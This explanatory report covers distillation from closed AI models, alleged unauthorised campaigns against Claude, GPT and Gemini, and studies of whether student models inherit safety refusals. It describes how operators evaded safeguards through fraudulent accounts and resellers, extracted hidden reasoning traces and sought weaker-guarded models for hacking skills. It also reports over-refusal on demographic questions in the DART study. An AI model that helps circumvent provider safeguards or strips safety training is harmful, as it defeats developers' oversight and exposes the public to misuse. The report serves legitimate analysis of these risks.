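# Distillation from closed AI models and the spread of safety behaviours between developers

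## What is distillation, and what can a student model copy through an API?

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers have used it for more than a decade to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and it works just as well when the teacher belongs to somebody else. The most capable language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are closed, which means that outsiders can send them questions and read the answers but cannot download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Customers reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get text back, and they can save the answers as a training set. What a student can learn from that set, including the teacher's cautious behaviour, depends on how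 language models learn and on what the API returns.

### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The model picks up facts, grammar and patterns of argument this way because they all help with prediction. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but is trained only to continue text plausibly, so it has no particular tendency to decline a dangerous request.

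Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response worth copying. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now shows an assistant answering questions, following instructions, or refusing a request for a weapon design. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who adapt the company's models, sets the minimum at ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

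In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs. Because the model tries out its own answers instead of copying others, it can find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Safety behaviours, meaning trained tendencies such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting uncertainty, come mostly from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

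### From the teacher's probabilities to the teacher's text

The idea of training a student model to copy a teacher is older than chatbots. In 2006, Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, into a single small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits them with the term "knowledge distillation".

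The probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers contain a lot of useful information. Shown a photograph of a BMW, it gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what the model has learned about how things resemble each other. So Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. To make the small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from, they divided the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For example, if the scores for the car, the truck and the carrot were 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities would be 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01% at T = 1, and about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5.

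In one of their experiments, they trained a student on soft targets for handwritten digits but removed every 3 from its training data. After they corrected a single setting, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. For example, the teacher gave "3" a higher probability when a 2 looked slightly like one.

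A year later, Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the form of distillation that matters for closed models. They wanted to shrink translation systems, but there are far too many possible output sentences for a student to match the teacher's probability for each one. Instead, they had the teacher translate every sentence in the training data, kept the best translation it found, and trained the student on those translations as if a person had written them. This worked even though a single output accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in German-to-English translation. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

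Kim and Rush owned their teacher model and could have inspected its internals, but their method needs only the teacher's text, which an API supplies. Researchers now call distillation white-box when the student's developer can see the teacher's token probabilities or internal states, and black-box when only the text is available. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the terms this way. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that only black-box distillation is possible with GPT-5 or Claude as the teacher, and they describe fine-tuning on the teacher's answers as the standard method.

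### The supervised loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the teacher's response, and q for the probability that the student assigns. The loss for one example is

L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The student's loss on a teacher's response is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the student gives to each token in the response, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum does not include the prompt tokens.

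Suppose a prompt asks for help with a burglary and the teacher model answers in three tokens. The probabilities here are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Teacher's token | Student's probability before | Loss before | Student's probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| can't | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
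| Total | | 3.10 | | 0.63 |

Before training, the student would have produced this refusal 4.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.10 × 0.90). Afterwards it does so about 53% of the time. Most of the original loss came from "can't", where the student would otherwise have complied, so training has the largest effect there. The formula doesn't distinguish safety behaviours from other text, so the student learns a refusal in the same way as it learns a recipe or a proof.

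The formula also shows that saved text loses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "can't" a probability of 0.7 and "can" 0.25, Hinton and colleagues' method would pass on both figures, while the saved text would contain only the word the teacher produced. A developer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each word came up, but would have to pay for each answer.

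Chen and colleagues point to two further weaknesses. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop. It also trains only on continuing text the teacher began, but in use it must continue its own text, so early mistakes compound. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token, addresses both problems but normally requires the teacher's probabilities. Chen and colleagues get part of the benefit from text alone. They collect the student's own answers once, before training, pair each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and train the student to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small open-weight students (models whose weights anyone can download), this matched or beat the best existing method in 15 of 16 comparisons. Having access only to text is therefore less limiting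 than the plain formula suggests.

### A student learns from the prompts somebody asked

The loss covers only prompts in the training set. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed the consequences in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), where they fine-tuned small models on two sets of ChatGPT answers. They called this practice "imitation" and kept "distillation" for cases where the developer knows how the teacher was built, but "distillation" now covers both. One set was broad and came mostly from conversations users had posted online. The other held 6,000 question-and-answer pairs written to resemble Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

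On that test, the student with 7 billion weights scored 17 before this training, 22 after training on the targeted set and 10 after training on the broad one. The student with 13 billion weights rose from 20 to 27 with the targeted set and fell to 15 with the broad one. ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the broadly trained student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, because it had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time and the trained one 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time.

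Some of this is dated, because the students were tiny by current standards and the largest training set held 150 million tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 6.4 billion tokens, more than forty times as many. The pessimism in the paper's title therefore does not apply well to a large developer with a strong base model. The point about coverage holds up better, since it follows from the loss itself. A soft target for a 2 contains information about 3s, but a written answer about sorting algorithms, at least on its face, contains very little information about how the teacher would handle a question about nerve agents. Students do generalise from similar prompts, but whoever picks the prompts largely decides which of the teacher's abilities and behaviours the student learns.

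### Four uses of a teacher

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model, including copying its answers.

The most familiar form of distillation uses synthetic data. The developer prompts the teacher for tasks, scenarios and worked solutions, then trains the student on the responses. Reasoning traces are a more valuable kind of synthetic data. A trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, and it shows the student how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Many US developers now hide their models' traces for this reason, though CNAS considers the concealment imperfect.

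In data cleaning, the teacher removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning from training material that came from elsewhere. The remaining use is grading, in which the student writes answers during reinforcement learning and the teacher scores them. This matters most where no simple check exists. Any program can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, as CNAS notes, but judging whether someone has correctly converted a whole codebase into another programming language takes a highly capable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that a Chinese competitor used Claude as this kind of grader.

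The safety behaviours a student inherits depend considerably on how the teacher is used. A student trained on synthetic data or traces copies the teacher's sentences, including any refusals. When the teacher only cleans data or grades answers, the student may never see a sentence the teacher wrote, and is influenced only by its judgements. A teacher told to mark down harmful answers would pass on some caution this way, but one told to score whether code works probably passes on none.

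### Three layers of safety

Arguments about whether distillation strips away safeguards often conflate three kinds that work differently. The first is behaviour trained into the model's weights, such as declining a request, giving a warning, or saying it does not know. The second is filters, which are separate programs that read prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. The third is account controls, such as identity checks, regional restrictions, monitoring of usage over time, and bans.

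A student model can imitate only the teacher's trained behaviour, because only that shows in the teacher's answers. An identity check leaves no trace in an answer. When a filter blocks a request, the customer gets an error or a stock notice, which a developer assembling training data will most likely delete, leaving no example of how to respond to that request.

Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body, says that such distillation can replicate capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". This is true of filters and account controls, because a student's developer has to build its own. For trained behaviour it is an empirical claim, and neither document includes a measurement. Early evidence from Gudibande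 and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their students produced less toxic text the more ChatGPT data they trained on, because they had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. But those students learned from ordinary conversations, including some in which ChatGPT had refused. A developer that asks a teacher only for code might collect a million answers with no refusals. The Forum warns that a student in this situation could keep strong coding abilities but little of its teacher's safety training.

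### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Some licences for open-weight models also permit it, and providers have sold it as a service. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced a tool that stored a large model's answers and used them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI closed the fine-tuning service behind this tool to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Amazon Web Services (AWS) still offers an equivalent, described in *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*. The customer picks a teacher and a student and supplies prompts from its own business, and the service collects the teacher's answers and trains the student on them. AWS advertises students that are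 up to 75% cheaper to run, with less than 2% loss of accuracy on some tasks.

Companies can also agree privately to allow distillation. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google has given Apple "complete access" to Gemini, which Apple can use to train small models on Gemini's answers and reasoning. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* says Apple is paying to do what Chinese companies are allegedly doing in secret.

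Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules, such as a ban on training competing models or on use from certain countries. The training step can be identical to that of authorised distillation. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for work that benefits a foreign adversary, while the Forum applies it to malicious actors in general. An American start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would be distilling without authorisation but would fall outside the CNAS definition.

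Whether the provider permits distillation also affects which safeguards apply to the finished student. A model made with OpenAI's tool stays on OpenAI's platform, where the company can apply its own filters and account checks. Apple's small models are meant to run on a phone with no internet connection, where filters on Google's servers can't screen their output, but Google knows who is building them and can negotiate over their protections. When distillation is unauthorised, the provider has no say over the student's safeguards and may not know that the student exists.

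## How much do developers train on closed models' outputs, and how is it known?

Nobody outside the companies involved can count how many of a closed model's answers end up in another developer's training data. The provider sees the requests but not how its answers are used afterwards, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. So the evidence is accusations, denials, some research papers that describe the practice openly, and one piece of sworn testimony. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which accused seven Chinese developers of distillation in 2026. Its latest counts for five of them total about 190 million exchanges with Claude between March and July.

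### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so by its description the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms.

Anthropic identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, and saw nearly half of that traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This would be strong evidence if outsiders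 could inspect it, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them.

Anthropic made the next accusation in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic attributed about 28.8 million exchanges, made through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Alibaba. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

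Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too and reported much larger counts in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | February disclosure | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
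| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The table's totals cover such different lengths of time that they are a poor guide to who used Claude most heavily. Per day, DeepSeek's July traffic was more than three times Moonshot's, though its total is about half as large. Alibaba's September figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two cannot be added. At least 120 million of the 151 million exchanges must be missing from the June figure, so Alibaba's operators sped up after 5 June or Anthropic found traffic it had missed. Faster use seems likelier to explain most of the increase, because the June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and Anthropic later reported a peak of nearly 3 million.

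### What a count of exchanges measures

These figures are lower bounds, since they cover only traffic that Anthropic detected and attributed to someone. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, says in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified them. The figures would also miss training on Claude's answers by developers who obtained them without querying Claude. For example, Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

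The counts may overstate the amount of training data, though, because some exchanges may have had other uses. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training, so some may only have served customers. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure.

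Exchanges also vary in length, and Anthropic gives no token counts. If each one held 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count would total 750 million tokens, about 12% the size of the fine-tuning set that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax's 13 million would total 65 billion, ten times that set. The February disclosure listed both companies under "industrial-scale campaigns", but on this assumption only MiniMax collected enough to make up most of the data in a large fine-tuning run.

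Providers find it even harder to establish whether the text was used to train a finished model. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It may be able to see more of a developer's training than one would expect. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and a developer that does this sends the provider a record of its work as it happens.

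Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it cited the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported. Many people online mocked the accusation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle claims that it downloaded authors' books from pirate libraries for training. That history weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but doesn't affect whether its counts are correct.

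### The resellers in between

Developers in China mostly reach closed American models through resellers, known as transfer stations, which buy access under false identities or with stolen payment details. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Many of those customers presumably just want to use Claude. As SCSP points out, a reseller's involvement does not prove that all its customers are distilling.

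Shared accounts make it harder to attribute traffic to a particular company. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that assigned every request from such an account to one developer would get the totals wrong. Anthropic says it attributes each campaign with high confidence, but it has not published its method for dividing up shared accounts.

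According to Anthropic, resellers often save users' conversations without telling them, then sell the conversations to developers as a second business. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company to harvest such conversations. As evidence, it says the service hides its connection to MiniMax and offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The hidden connection is suspicious, if Anthropic is right about it. The product range is weaker evidence, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and have little need of a reseller for them.

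### What the developers were after

The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. In the February count, MiniMax sought coding and tool use, and Moonshot sought these plus data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. By the summer, several companies were trying to obtain the reasoning traces that Anthropic withholds from customers, and Anthropic concedes that some attempts got past its protections. Zhipu also sought hacking skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff gave up on Claude Fable, which has stricter safeguards against cyber misuse, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

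None of these lists includes refusals or other safety behaviours, so the resulting training sets probably contain few examples of Claude declining a request. The forwarded customer traffic could be an exception, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi allegedly sent their own users' conversations to Claude, and some users ask for things Claude refuses. It is not known whether the companies kept those refusals or filtered them out.

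Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's wording to teach its models a policy of its own, which was to avoid subjects that Claude discusses freely. A student model could therefore learn caution that its teacher lacks.

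### OpenAI, Google and the US government

Other providers have published less. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models. Just Security treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's account. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and occasionally some to Russia. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 requests aimed at its Gemini models and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

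OpenAI gave more detail on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that operators had found a way to make its models reproduce reasoning that was meant to stay hidden. It first noticed the activity in early July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it could not tell whether all the activity was connected.

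Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, a story for the security news site CyberScoop, noted that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told the site it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That same summer, Anthropic accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning by a similar route, which gives OpenAI's claim some support. But the two companies share threat information with others in the industry, so the accusations may not be independent.

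The US government has made broader accusations. In an April memo, the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable to build it. He said that Moonshot had developed an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) observed in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not say how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before the story appeared.

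The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the claim about K3 in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, published on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They went further than the providers by calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

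The agencies' passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the teacher models and the skills taken but give no underlying records, and the lists have problems. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but then the stated period is wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, but OpenAI released it as an open-weight model, so nobody needs covert access to use it.

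Anthropic's September report also only partly supports the government's claim about K3. It describes heavy use of Claude by Moonshot, mainly of the Opus models, but the only attempt to copy Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The government could still be right, as its claim may rest on intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. But the public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude in general is much stronger than the evidence that it copied Fable to make K3.

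### Beijing's denial and China's published research

The Chinese government has answered more fully than the accused companies. In July, its commerce ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University points out this combination in its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. After the agencies' advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*.

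The ministry's defence of the technique is fair, but the flat denial conflicts with what Chinese researchers have published. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

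Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a small model to write such plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a developer pays for one expensive answer and can then reuse it in training as often as it likes.

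This evidence is better than the providers' in that the researchers describe their own work and have no obvious reason to invent it. But the evidence is much smaller in scale, and none of the papers, as Reuters describes them, involves fake accounts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, with exceptions, so publishing the method doesn't settle whether it was allowed. The papers do show that training on American models' outputs was a normal research method in China, including at Alibaba, well before Anthropic's first disclosure.

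Reuters also found official encouragement for distillation, including in a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, but no instruction to distil American models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

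### American and European developers

The clearest admission by the head of a company came from Elon Musk, whose American company xAI makes the Grok models. When he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he was asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. He first called this a "general practice" among AI companies and then conceded that xAI had "partly" done it, LatestLY reports. An admission under oath about one's own company is stronger evidence than an accusation against a competitor. His remark about other companies is weaker evidence, because it made xAI's conduct look ordinary. The reported exchange doesn't show how much xAI took or for which model.

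American academics have openly trained models on closed models' outputs for years, as Gudibande and colleagues did with ChatGPT. None of the developers that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies have named for this is American or European, but that is weak evidence that few American or European developers do it. Much of what exposes the Chinese campaigns, such as false identities and traffic through resellers, comes from evading a ban on access from China. A company in San Francisco or Paris can open an account in its own name, and its requests for code will look much like those of any other software business.

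American companies also disagree about how alarming the practice is. In July, Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Caixin Global reports that the signatories called distillation ubiquitous and essential. Distillation here includes companies distilling their own models, so the claim doesn't show how many train on a rival's.

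## Does a student model inherit its teacher's refusals?

A student model that imitates Claude may learn to decline what Claude declines, or it may learn to code like Claude without picking up any of its caution. The small students that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers fit the first possibility. The warnings from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum assume the second.

Many student models already refuse harmful requests before distillation starts, and training on another model's answers can weaken those refusals. In one experiment, this happened even though most of the answers were themselves refusals. Researchers usually test this by sending the student harmful requests and having another model label each answer safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the percentage of answers labelled unsafe.

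### A student trained on harmless medical answers

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) used Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model, as the teacher and queried it as if it were closed. They collected its answers to 25,000 questions from public medical datasets and trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on them, at a cost of about $12. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small number of added ones. They then gave each model 50 harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm, drug misuse and bioterrorism. A safety classifier marked 86% of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of Llama's before the training.

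Fifty prompts make a small test, but all the models got the same ones, so their answers can be compared prompt by prompt. The student and the teacher received different verdicts on only ten prompts. Since the student gave exactly ten more unsafe answers (43 against 33), it must have answered unsafely on every prompt where the teacher did, plus those ten. If chance alone decided which model did worse on each of the ten, the same model would do worse on all of them about once in 500 tries. On 5,000 further prompts, which another model generated as paraphrases, the student gave unsafe answers 65% of the time, the teacher 49% and the original Llama 48%. So the student was probably less safe than both.

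The teacher is a bigger problem, because a model that answers two-thirds of harmful prompts unsafely has little caution to pass on. It's also unclear how cautious Meditron was. Jahan and Sun report that it gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the 50 prompts, which is hard to reconcile with an unsafe rate of 66% unless the classifier marked many refusals and warnings as unsafe.

The student also didn't learn to write much like Meditron. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to harmless questions scored 0.42 against Meditron's, compared with 0.50 for the original Llama. A second measure showed a small gain, from 0.32 to 0.35. Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers and safety doesn't, but their figures better support the narrower claim that training on harmless answers made Llama more willing to give harmful ones. Some of this change may just be the model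 learning to answer questions. The original Llama already failed to refuse 78% of the harmful prompts, yet only 46% of its answers were unsafe, so many of its non-refusals must have been harmless or useless.

### The same damage without a teacher

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using students that had already been through thorough safety training. Each teacher was a larger chat model from the same family as its student, with one pair each from Llama (8 billion weights to 3 billion), Gemma (9 billion to 2 billion) and Qwen (7 billion to 3 billion). The students trained on Dolly, a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Because all the models are open-weight, the students could learn from the teachers' token probabilities as well as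 from the reference answers.

They also varied the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They trained some students on the reference answers alone, with no teacher. The table gives unsafe rates in per cent on two collections of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, no template | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
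|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on both tests. Training without a teacher (last column) reduced safety as much as distillation did for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. So a good part of the apparent failure to inherit caution is the ordinary effect of fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless text. The students did keep some of their caution. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, no distilled student's unsafe rate went above 6%.

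In tests by Budathoki and colleagues, Gemma's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the chat template, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. They conclude that the student's template causes most of the harm, but these figures suggest that the combination does. The 51% case is the closest to distilling a closed chat model, where both sides normally use chat formatting because the provider formats the teacher's input and the developer wants a chatbot.

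### Training on refusals can backfire

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding a closed teacher's refusals to the training data makes student models safer. The team sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and trained three open-weight students on its answers. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, on which o1-mini itself gives unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

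| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three unsafe rates went up. Llama's rise could be chance, but repeated runs confirmed the other two. The increases weren't due to LoRA, since Gemma's unsafe rate still reached 19.8% when the team retrained all the model's weights.

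Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to what they call boundary answers, which address the subject but avoid the dangerous part, for instance by discussing a controversial piece of history or picking the safe option in a multiple-choice question. These made up 33% of o1-mini's answers, and simple refusals made up about 57%. When the team removed the boundary answers and retrained the models, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started. Gemma still got worse, but by less than half as much.

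This last column is some of the best evidence that refusals can pass through text alone, which is all that an API supplies. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, though, and removing a third of the data makes the dataset smaller as well as changing its content. The students also lost some ability as they became safer. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 70% to 61%, and Qwen's from 92% to 88%.

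Lost refusals explain only part of the rise in the middle column. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. The test doesn't count such answers as unsafe, so a model can appear safe because it doesn't understand the dangerous questions. After training, the share of incoherent or irrelevant answers fell, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much.

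### Refusals and harm can move separately

A drop in refusals isn't always bad, as *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows with questions about demographic groups. A religious body may prefer members of its own faith when it hires a teacher of religion, but a software company has no such justification for considering an applicant's faith. Safety-trained models often treat the two cases alike or decline to answer. The team had DeepSeek-Chat explain 4,800 cases with known answers, then trained Llama 3 8B on the explanations. The student's accuracy rose from 39% to about 68%.

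However, the distilled student's explanations got worse. On 435 of 1,624 test prompts (26.8%), it wrote a more harmful explanation than it had before training, most often because it no longer pointed out a harmful assumption. The teacher's explanations had such faults on only 2.0% of prompts. Most of the harm therefore arose while the student was learning, and checking the teacher's text for bad content would have missed it. DeepSeek-Chat also judged the explanations, which isn't ideal, but it agreed fairly well with human raters.

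Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 cases and trained the student on those too, which cut the number to 119. By their description, this extra training used the same prompts as the final count, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. A separate test on 280 open questions about medicine, law, policy and education is more reassuring. Refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%, and the share of suitable answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. Presumably, most of the refusals that disappeared had been unwarranted.

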